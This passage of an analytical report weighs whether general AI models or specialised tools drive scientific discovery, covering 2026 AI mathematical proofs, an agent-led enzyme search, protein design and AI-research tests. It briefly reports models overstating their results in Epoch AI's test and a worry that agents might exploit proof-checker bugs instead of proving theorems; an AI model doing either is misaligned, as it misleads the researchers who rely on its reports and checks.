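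OpenAI also settled a more general form of the question behind AlphaTensor's work, which is how the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows with *n*. The usual method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Andreas Maier wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI had proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. AlphaTensor had searched for faster ways to multiply small matrices and could not have produced a proof about every possible method.

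The general model's result may be less useful, though. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *What AI math is like* that most of AI's recent algorithms appear "galactic", meaning that they are faster only for inputs too large to matter. Suppose that a method took *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps instead of the usual *n*<sup>3</sup>, but each step took a billion times as long. It would become faster only once *n*<sup>0.75</sup> exceeded a billion, which happens at *n* = 10<sup>12</sup>. A matrix of that size has 10<sup>24</sup> entries, more than all the world's computers could store. An engineer working with matrices of ordinary size might prefer the narrow system's discovery.

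On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 proposal that the prime numbers stay very close to a predicted distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

These results count against the claim that a narrow system always wins at its own task. They don't prove that breadth was the cause, because the general models were also newer and had far more computing power than AlphaTensor or AlphaProof. They also don't show how much breadth was necessary. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). That is broad compared with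 AlphaTensor, but it is all mathematics, so a model trained only on mathematics might have found the same proof. Someone could test this by training two models with equal computing power, one on mathematics alone and one on all subjects, and giving both the same unsolved problems.

### How much did people contribute?

A general-purpose model took part in each of these results, but its independence varied a lot.

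| Result in 2026 | What the AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Wrote and checked the formal proof over eleven days | The original proof, the goal and occasional comments |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours | The problem, and possibly the approach, which is disputed |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Produced the proof | Hard to tell, since OpenAI names no human authors |
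| Elliptic curves of record rank | Ran or assisted searches | A search technique from 2006 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Made a crucial suggestion and wrote the formal proof | Months of expert guidance |

The disagreement over Navier–Stokes is about who chose the approach. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been building on a programme that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had started. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. If the agents chose the approach themselves, the result is strong evidence that they can direct difficult research. If somebody pointed them towards it, their work is still remarkable, but a person made one of the most important decisions.

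The elliptic-curve records relied on a human technique. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> + *xy* = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians can combine solutions that are whole numbers or fractions to make new ones, and the curve's rank is roughly how many independent solutions they need to generate all the rest. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that the previous advance in the record took people 18 years, before Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude broke the record in days.

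By October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in November, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from 29 to 32 using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI thus helped people get much more out of an existing idea. An expert with a specialised search program and enough computing power might have done the same. Aguirre expects this kind of success from tools.

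Work on the Riemann hypothesis allows a rough comparison between Claude working mostly alone and Claude working with an expert. In August, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product of the request.

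Another copy of Claude instructed one of the agents involved. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records that this agent worked for about three and a half hours, found that the idea it had been given did not work, and then used the same mathematical object in a way nobody had suggested.

The full proof came after months of work with Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, he started in an easier area of mathematics and steered the work towards one that might let him combine two ideas. Late in the argument, Claude made a crucial suggestion. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on mathematics and AI, concluded that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to need its human guide's expertise. The comparison with August suggests that expert direction still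 helped with the hardest problem, but not that it will keep helping. It is an imperfect comparison, because the November effort may also have had a better model and more computing time.

OpenAI's other results point towards more autonomy. Torres notes that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's long collaboration with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Choosing a suitable problem is still a contribution, but a small one compared with months of guidance. It is unclear, however, how many prompts failed. If OpenAI tried 500 problems, its model is a formidable independent researcher, but if it tried 500,000, the results may owe more to the number of attempts than to the model's skill.

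### Does mathematics predict laboratory science?

The Riemann proof shows how quickly computers can settle a mathematical claim, without any experiment. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it stated the right theorem and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted every step. A 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online the day Alpöge released the code, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

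*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in newly discovered bugs in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to, but he built a checker that has been formally proved correct, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

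No drug developer has anything similar. The lung drug rentosertib, for example, will not have Phase III results until late 2029, and even those will leave some questions open. And no one could write "cure Alzheimer's disease" as one line of code that a computer could mark true or false.

The cost of checking ideas affects which abilities matter. As an invented example, suppose one idea in 10,000 is right, checking a proof costs $1 and testing an idea in a laboratory costs $10,000. On average, a mathematician would spend $10,000 on checks for every success, and a biologist would spend $100 million. The mathematician can afford an AI system with poor judgement that makes a huge number of attempts, but the biologist can't. If better judgement made one idea in 100 right, the mathematician would save $9,900 per success and the biologist $99 million.

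So success in mathematics is a good guide to laboratory science only if it comes from judgement rather than sheer volume of work. The evidence includes both kinds of success. If all of OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work on Navier–Stokes. Biologists could not complete a century of mouse experiments in that time, however much they spent. Results from a single prompt are better evidence of judgement, though their strength also depends on how many attempts the model made internally and how many prompts failed.

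Another reason for caution is that skill at proofs does not guarantee that a model can read experimental results reliably, which a virtual biologist would have to do before choosing the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in the same month as the company's Navier–Stokes proof, scored only 53.7% on the questions in *Science Edge Evaluation*. Many of the errors came from reading images, which mathematicians rarely need to do, so the score does not mean the model reasons badly, and better image recognition might raise it quickly.

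The mathematical results should still raise anyone's estimate of what general AI could contribute to science. It is now very hard to doubt that a language model can produce an important new idea, though a supporter of specialised tools could reasonably have doubted it a few years ago. Amodei's virtual biologist needs to invent methods and connect distant pieces of knowledge, and general models have done comparable things in number theory. How much this would speed up medicine depends on how often medical progress is delayed by a missing idea.

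The order in which general models succeed in other fields would help show how widely the lesson applies. If they succeed in mathematics because answers there are easy to check, they should next do best in areas such as software, chip design and cryptography, where computers can test most candidates. They should do fairly well at predicting which materials are stable, and remain weakest at choosing drug targets. If general reasoning matters more, the gap between their performance in mathematics and biology should close quickly even though biological experiments remain slow. A fair measure would be how many of a system's first ten proposals succeed, because making a million guesses would not raise the score.

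### Solving a problem and understanding it

Some mathematicians think these contests measure the wrong thing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

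The Riemann proof, two months later, was an extreme example. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Experts could not make sense of his short outline either. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why.

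The medallists' objection is weaker in medicine, where patients mainly want treatments that work. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they acted on the brain, and few people would have preferred to wait for an explanation. If an AI system designed a safe drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease, the drug would be a major benefit even if nobody could explain how it worked.

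Understanding a result still affects what researchers can do next. A biologist who knows why a drug works can look for a better one, or guess which other diseases it might treat, without the system that found it. If general AI produces results that people can't follow, only general AI may be able to build on them. Science would then depend on it, even in fields where experts with specialised tools could have made progress more slowly and in ways people could follow. That dependence is a problem for Aguirre, who wants people at the centre of research, but it also weakens the argument that general AI has proved necessary, because general AI would have created some of the need.

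If mathematicians extract the main ideas of the Riemann proof within a few years and use them to prove other theorems, that would show that AI's discoveries can feed back into human research. If they still don't understand the proof in a decade, the medallists' distinction between solving a problem and understanding it will look more important than it does now.

### Judging systems that combine both

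Most serious attempts at scientific discovery now use general models and specialised tools together. The Riemann proof depended on Alpöge's direction, Claude and Lean. Lean contributed no ideas, but it gave other people a reason to believe the result. All three may have been necessary, in which case each could be credited with the whole proof and their shares of the credit would add up to more than 100%.

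Researchers can study such combinations with an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much the result depended on it. Han and colleagues ran a similar test by giving eleven of their models optional tools. One model could only search the web, while the other ten could also write and run code. The best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%, but a weaker model, Qwen3.8 Flash, went from 36.6% to 45.5%. Across all eleven models, using tools corrected 708 answers and spoiled 250 that had been right. Adding a tool can therefore make a system worse on some problems, especially if it can't distinguish reliable output from unreliable output.

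The test did not include tools built for science, such as AlphaFold, so it can't show what a general model gains from them. A fuller experiment would vary both parts. In this illustration with invented numbers, human experts take part in all four arrangements, and each arrangement faces 100 research tasks of equal difficulty:

| | Without a general agent | With a general agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Without specialised tools** | 5 solved | 20 solved |
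| **With specialised tools** | 30 solved | 60 solved |

Adding the agent raises the number of solved tasks by 15 (from 5 to 20) if the experts have no specialised tools, and by 30 (from 30 to 60) if they already have them. Averaging the two gains gives the agent credit for 22.5 tasks. The tools add 25 tasks without the agent and 40 with it, an average of 32.5. The two averages add up to the 55 additional tasks that the experts solve with both. Economists call this way of dividing credit the Shapley value.

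Removing one part from the complete system would give a misleading measure of that part's contribution. Without the agent, the team loses 30 of its 60 successes, so the agent's developer could claim credit for half. Without the tools, the team loses 40, so the toolmaker could claim two-thirds. Both claims are accurate, but they count 15 successes twice, because those tasks were solved only by the two together. The Shapley method splits credit for those 15 equally by convention, so the split doesn't show how much of the work each part did.

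The experiment would also need to be fairly large. The two shares of credit differ by 10 tasks, the same as the difference between 30 and 20 in the table. If each arrangement were tested on its own random set of 100 tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, though it would be very unlikely to produce the jump from 30 to 60.

General AI is necessary only if the benefits people want require solving more than the 30 tasks that experts solve with specialised tools and no agent. Shares of credit do not settle this. If solving 25 tasks would be enough, the agent is useful but unnecessary, despite its credit for 22.5. If the benefits require 50, the agent and the tools are both necessary, since the agent solves only 20 tasks without the tools.

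If a better agent solved 55 tasks without specialised tools and the other three numbers in the table stayed the same, its credit would rise from 22.5 to 40, and the tools' credit would fall from 32.5 to 15. Experts with specialised tools would still solve 30 tasks, so if 30 was enough before, it would still be enough, even though a newspaper might reasonably report that general AI now deserved most of the credit.

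The number of tasks solved also doesn't measure their importance. The 30 tasks that the agent adds when the experts already have specialised tools might all be minor, or one might be the key to Alzheimer's disease. Before the experiment begins, the organisers should therefore agree on which tasks matter most and how many would be enough. They should also let the team without the agent keep working after the deadline. If that team solves the other 30 tasks two years later, the agent was needed only for speed, and people can debate how much the two-year delay matters.

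The design could include one more team, with experts, specialised tools and a general model that answers questions but takes no action. If this team solved 55 tasks, most of the agent's advantage would come from its breadth, and giving up its autonomy, as Aguirre proposes, would mean solving five fewer tasks in a hundred.

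## What do the successes and failures of autonomous AI scientists show?

A computer can check a mathematical proof within a day, but an AI system that studies nature usually has to wait for experiments. By late 2026, teams of AI agents had found an unfamiliar set of genes in viruses and designed proteins that worked in the laboratory. In a field where experiments are comparatively quick, agents had also failed at research problems that people had already solved.

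### How one of these systems works

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the few parts that most AI scientists share. A language model searches published papers, writes and runs code, and operates other software. Developers usually divide the work among several agents with different roles, including a critic that looks for mistakes, and the agents revise their ideas in response. A shared notebook carries information from one step to the next. Only a minority of these systems control laboratory equipment.

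Anthropic used a system of this kind to search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. The company's scientists describe the project in a paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives figures for each step:

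1. The scientists wrote one brief, asking Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins.
2. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second agent reviewed it, and agents added new tasks as they went along.
3. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them.
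4. They looked more closely at promising candidates and filed 19 reports.
5. People read the reports and ran the laboratory experiments.

Between the brief and the reports, the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 separate sessions.

### What the agents found

The best-known find came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the copies and checked whether any known system or published paper matched it.

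Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a stretch of DNA about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, although ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR repeats.

Yoon and colleagues explain why ordinary software might have missed it. A conventional search looks for features that somebody listed in advance, so it misses unexpected ones. A human expert could notice something strange but can't read billions of sequences.

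This is a reasonable argument for a system that can both read widely and recognise something odd. But programs that detect repeated DNA have existed since the 1990s, and a biologist who ran one on the DNA beside every known reverse transcriptase would presumably have found the same arrays. Somebody could run that search now. If ART appeared among a few dozen results, a specialised tool and a good idea would have been enough, but if it appeared among 50,000 repeats of no interest, the discovery depended mostly on the agents' judgement.

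Nobody has yet reported what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them for something. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. Anthropic announced the find in September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which still described the function as unknown after a revision on 28 October.

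Only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, according to Anthropic, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. It is therefore plausible that ART could become a useful tool, but it is roughly where CRISPR was in the 1990s, when biologists knew about the repeats but not their purpose. The time it takes to discover ART's function will be more informative than the original search. Discovering CRISPR's function took about 18 years. If agents and a laboratory discover ART's in one or two, Amodei will have a better example, though part of the speedup will come from what biologists have already learned from CRISPR.

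### Who found it, and how much did people help?

Amodei announced an enzyme system as a "Claude-led discovery". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already discovered it. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* that Mestre had worked on the system for four years. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to a caption in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

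Mestre told CNN in October that the two results were "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot show that it did. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team cannot read them.

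The preprint offers some evidence that Claude noticed the repeats for itself. Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a model that had also learned about Mestre's work might have produced the same signals. A neutral biologist could learn more by comparing Mestre's dated drafts with the complete record of the agents' sessions.

Mestre thinks human direction is the likelier explanation. He told CNN that the search probably relied on more prior knowledge and guidance than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic says its scientists supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Even if that is right, the prompt contained an important decision, because it pointed the agents at a family of enzymes that had already given biologists useful tools. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted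 that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts".

If Mestre is right about his own results, the search did not give science anything it would otherwise have lacked, since he would presumably have published them. The search may still have saved time. *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic hopes searches like this could compress weeks or months of expert analysis into hours. But Mestre's research doesn't clearly show what people can do without general AI, because he used Claude extensively in it.

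If most of the other 18 reports describe new systems that survive testing, the agents have good judgement. If ART was the only one worth pursuing, the agents may just have produced enough candidates for an expert to find something interesting. Either way, biologists had to read only 19 reports instead of reviewing 3,564 candidates.

### Proteins that worked in the laboratory

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a stronger laboratory result in protein design. The task was to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, and designing a new binder has traditionally taken an engineer months.

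Claude designed the proteins by operating publicly available specialised models, of the kind protein engineers already use, so this was a mixed system. Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach, used some models to generate shapes and sequences, and used others to predict how each design would fit. It revised the designs over several rounds and picked 30 for each target. People wrote the instructions, approved requests such as network access, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

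| Set-up | Limits | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours; 12,500 hours of graphics-chip time | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | The same | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours and 2,500 chip-hours for each target | 35.1% |
| Typical design campaign | Varies | 10–15% |

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. (Anthropic left out a sixteenth because the laboratory data were inconclusive.) Working on one target at a time seems to have helped, but Claude also had more than twice as much computing per target when it worked that way, which could explain the improvement.

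Claude's results are impressive beside those of human designers, though the comparison is not quite fair. Adaptyv Bio ran a public competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1, and 3.7% of the entries bound, compared with 40% of Claude's designs in the one-target set-up. Claude's top-ranked design also beat the winner of the competition, which drew 245 designs. But the entrants may have had much less computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Claude's computing allowance for one target would cost $5,000. A comparison with a few of the best human teams, given the same allowance, would be more informative than one with everyone who entered.

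Success also varied a lot between targets. Claude produced 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, and none was confirmed to bind. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a target of the arthritis drug Humira, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

Adaptyv Bio concluded that Claude was "at least expert-level at orchestrating protein design tools", but when it asked whether AI could now solve all diseases, it answered "Well no, not yet". Minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and a tight binder is only an early step towards a drug. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages, and this is another success in the design stage, where specialised AI was already strongest. The new part is that a general model did the work of the specialist who normally runs the tools. That supports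 the general-necessity view on cost and speed, but gives no reason to think that people couldn't have designed the same binders.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could interpret measurements. Given a contract laboratory's raw files for one chemical sample, Claude Opus 5 calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It proposed the same follow-up experiment that the laboratory had independently run. From the new data, it first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. General models did poorly at reading pictures of spectra in *Science Edge Evaluation*, and working from raw numbers, as Claude did here, may avoid some of those errors. One routine sample is too few to show how reliably Claude can interpret such data.

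### Two failures in AI research

Agents have done worse when asked to come up with the central idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a method for training AI systems as good as one that people had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

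The models' write-ups overstated these results. In biology, where checking a claim can take months, an exaggerated report could waste more time than the agent saved. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished human work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did that work rejected both results. This points to a weakness in research judgement rather than in programming.

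Two questions is a very small sample. An agent that satisfied the authors half the time would still have a 25% chance of failing both. The authors had also answered the questions themselves, and might have judged a different approach too harshly. A better design would have reviewers judge a mix of papers by agents and by people, without knowing which were which.

These failures still deserve some weight, because AI research should suit agents well. They are good programmers, and they can run experiments on a computer, without growing cells or recruiting patients. If agents struggle to find good ideas there, we should hesitate to assume they can already find them in medicine. But a few thousand dollars doesn't buy many AI training experiments, so a shortage of experiments might explain part of Epoch's result.

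### Are current agents built for discovery?

Bisht and colleagues published their case against autonomous AI scientists in May 2026, before these tests. They accept that agents are useful as "co-scientists" that share the work with people, but argue that agents cannot yet complete the whole cycle of discovery in the natural sciences. They also argue that larger models and better tools will not be enough to change this. They make an exception for mathematics, where software can verify a result in seconds. The later evidence supports some of their four arguments more than others.

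**Choosing problems.** In the search for a better battery material, somebody has to decide whether the field most needs higher conductivity, longer life or easier manufacture. Bisht and colleagues say that people still make such decisions, and that AI pushes them towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%. (AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect within protein science.)

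The 2026 results fit this description. People chose the problem every time, and Anthropic picked mostly well-studied protein targets so that it could compare its results with published ones. Nobody asked the agents to choose problems, so these projects provide little evidence about how well agents would choose them. A funder could find out by collecting proposals from agents and scientists, hiding from reviewers who wrote each one, and following up the proposals they ranked highest.

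A model that learns from papers misses much of what experienced scientists know, because papers rarely mention that a published recipe needs an adjustment or that three laboratories tried an idea and gave up. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained partly on failed chemical reactions was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new crystals. They also cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after evidence contradicted it in only 26%.

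The protein project suggests that people can write down more of this knowledge than the argument implies. Anthropic's instructions to Claude were about 30,000 tokens (very roughly 20,000 words), and anyone can now reuse them. The instructions still contain human expertise, but people have to supply it only once. Claude also corrected its own chemical analysis, which is the kind of self-checking that Ríos-García and colleagues found to be rare, though one example can't overturn a finding based on 25,000 runs.

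A harder test is whether an agent would accept evidence that contradicts what it has learned. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the result. The agent that found ART detected something unusual, but the finding did not contradict an established theory. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) is otherwise impressed by what general models can do, but also considers their ability to overturn a field's assumptions unproven.

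**Similar ideas.** Developers usually train language models to give answers that people prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards conventional hypotheses. They gave 12 leading models 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For materials science, answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from one model.

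They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set contained. Ten hypotheses from a single materials-science model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, and taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. Researchers who consult several chatbots may therefore get much less variety than they think.

The experiment does not show that the additional training is the cause, since that would require testing the same models before and after it. It also does not show whether people would do better, because ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might also have similar ideas. Later results suggest that models with similar wording can still perform differently. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from the same company, yet only one of them could design a binder for TNFα. In the enzyme search, the variety came from the data, because hundreds of similar agents could each examine different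 DNA.

Most benchmarks are unsuitable for testing AI scientists because they ask a model for one answer, while a scientist has to keep changing plans as results come in. Some don't even measure the skill they are supposed to. For example, Bisht and colleagues cite models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays.

This criticism applies to many benchmarks, but the binder project and Epoch's test avoid most of it. Outside laboratories measured whether the proteins bound, and Epoch's models had to run a series of experiments. The agents did well when people had defined success precisely, but poorly when the work needed an original idea. This pattern broadly supports Bisht and colleagues, but it rests on few tests and could change quickly.

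The paper supports Aguirre less than its title suggests. It objects to how developers currently build AI scientists and proposes remedies, such as training agents on simulations and recording failed experiments. It endorses the goal of autonomous AI scientists, partly because a shortage of expert judgement can limit scientific progress, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting powerful AI.

### What a failure can mean

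When an agent fails to make a discovery, general AI may be unnecessary for that problem, or the agent may not yet be good enough, or it may have had too few experiments. The failure alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but further tests can:

| Explanation | What to try next | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General AI is unnecessary | Give the problem to experts with specialised tools | The experts solve it |
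| The agent is not good enough | Give a better agent the same data and budget | The better agent solves it |
| The agent had too few experiments | Give the same agent more experiments | It solves the problem |

Only success by experts using specialised tools is evidence that general AI is unnecessary. If nobody tries those tools on the problem, even a hundred failed agents would provide almost no evidence about whether the tools are enough.

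People had already invented the training method in Epoch's test, so inventing it did not require an autonomous AI scientist. But a better agent might also have found it, perhaps sooner. Repeating the test with ten times the budget would help show whether the models lacked ideas or the means to try them out.

Poorly organised data can also make a capable agent fail. Anthropic points out that an agent can ruin an analysis by using coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, or by treating a partial genome as a complete one. A biologist who has worked with the database for years might know to avoid these mistakes. If cleaning up the database lets the same agent succeed, its reasoning was not the main problem.

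### A test with sealed discoveries

In 2021, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, to build an AI system by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues describe it as an aspirational endpoint for the field. Meeting the challenge would be a clear sign that AI systems can do major scientific work autonomously, but prizes can come decades after a discovery, and one prize would not show whether experts with specialised tools could have made the same discovery a year later.

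A test with sealed discoveries could give an answer much sooner. Organisers would ask laboratories for discoveries that they had confirmed but not yet published. A neutral body would keep each discovery secret and give competitors only the question and the data available before the discovery. On each problem, an autonomous agent would compete against a team of experts with specialised tools. Adding a third competitor, a team of experts with the same tools and a general model, would separate the value of breadth from the value of autonomy.

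The details would matter a lot:

- **Secrecy.** The organisers should freeze the agent's model before they collect the discoveries. They should also reject any discovery that its finders had entered into a commercial AI system, because otherwise a dispute like Mestre's could undermine the result. Each problem can serve only once, since later models may learn the answer, as happened in Epoch's test.
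- **Budgets.** Agents cost less than scientists, so an equal total budget could leave the experts with little money for experiments. Each team should get the same number of experiments at the same contract laboratory, the same deadline, and an equal sum for everything else.
- **False leads.** Some problems should come from projects in which a promising idea turned out to be wrong. A team that claimed success on one of these would lose points, which would penalise exaggerated reports.
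- **Judging.** Reviewers should not know which team wrote each report. They should also accept a correct answer that differs from the sealed one, provided that a new experiment confirms it.

Bisht and colleagues suggest that AI scientists should register every hypothesis in a public archive before testing it. The same rule would help here, with the archive kept private until the end. Reviewers could then see how many ideas a team tried before one succeeded.

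The number of problems needed depends on how differently the teams perform. Suppose the agent can solve 50% of the problems and the experts 30%, and exactly one of the two succeeds on 40%. The organisers would need about 75 problems for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent could solve 60% and the experts 20%, with exactly one succeeding on half the problems, the organisers would need fewer than 30. At a hypothetical $200,000 per team per problem, testing three teams on 75 problems would cost $45 million, or 2.5% of the $1.8 billion committed to Biohub's data programme.

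If the experts solved as many problems as the agent, that would be strong evidence that specialised tools are enough for discoveries like these, at least compared with current agents. If the agent solved twice as many by the same deadline, it would clearly be faster.

The test would be biased because people made all the sealed discoveries, so it would leave out anything that only general AI could find. The organisers could partly correct for this by adding problems that good laboratories had worked on for years and abandoned. These would have no sealed answers, so the organisers would have to test proposed solutions by experiment. If an agent solved several of these problems while experts given extra time solved none, that would be much better evidence that some discoveries need general AI than anything agents had achieved in biology by December 2026.

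## What if intelligence is not what holds science back?

The test with sealed discoveries would show which kind of team makes discoveries sooner. But a discovery helps patients only after somebody has turned it into a treatment and tested it in people. On the bottleneck view, medicine advances only as fast as people can do that work and collect the data that discoveries depend on. If so, better AI of either kind will bring benefits slowly until something else speeds up those steps.

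### Data, regulation and incentives

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky argues that data, regulation and incentives hold back cancer treatment more than a lack of intelligence does. Javorsky is a physician who has conducted clinical trials and co-founded companies. She now works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded.

Her broadest argument is that medicine has already had an explosion of knowledge, and it has brought little benefit. She writes that, by some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, but the number of new drugs approved each year has not greatly increased. When her father fell ill with oesophageal cancer, the five-year survival rate in the medical literature was 20%. Fourteen years later, it was 21.9%.

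This argument is weaker than it looks. Anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year. The volume of medical data might grow that fast, but doctors' understanding can't. More data is also very different from the millions of workers, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, that Amodei imagines. Javorsky is more convincing about particular obstacles.

One obstacle is that researchers can't easily collect the data they need. Transformer points out that measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, and nobody can watch those same cells become resistant to a drug. Researchers can follow a cancer over time in mice, but Javorsky says that 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in people.

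She also blames the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for judging drugs by a 1962 framework that assumes one disease, one drug and one average result. A drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients may fail because it does nothing for the other 70%. Its average effect is only 30% of its effect in the patients it helps, and the number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, so the trial would need about 11 times as many patients as one that enrolled only those the drug helps. A test that identified those patients in advance would remove most of the increase, but finding one is a scientific problem, so this obstacle is partly a lack of knowledge.

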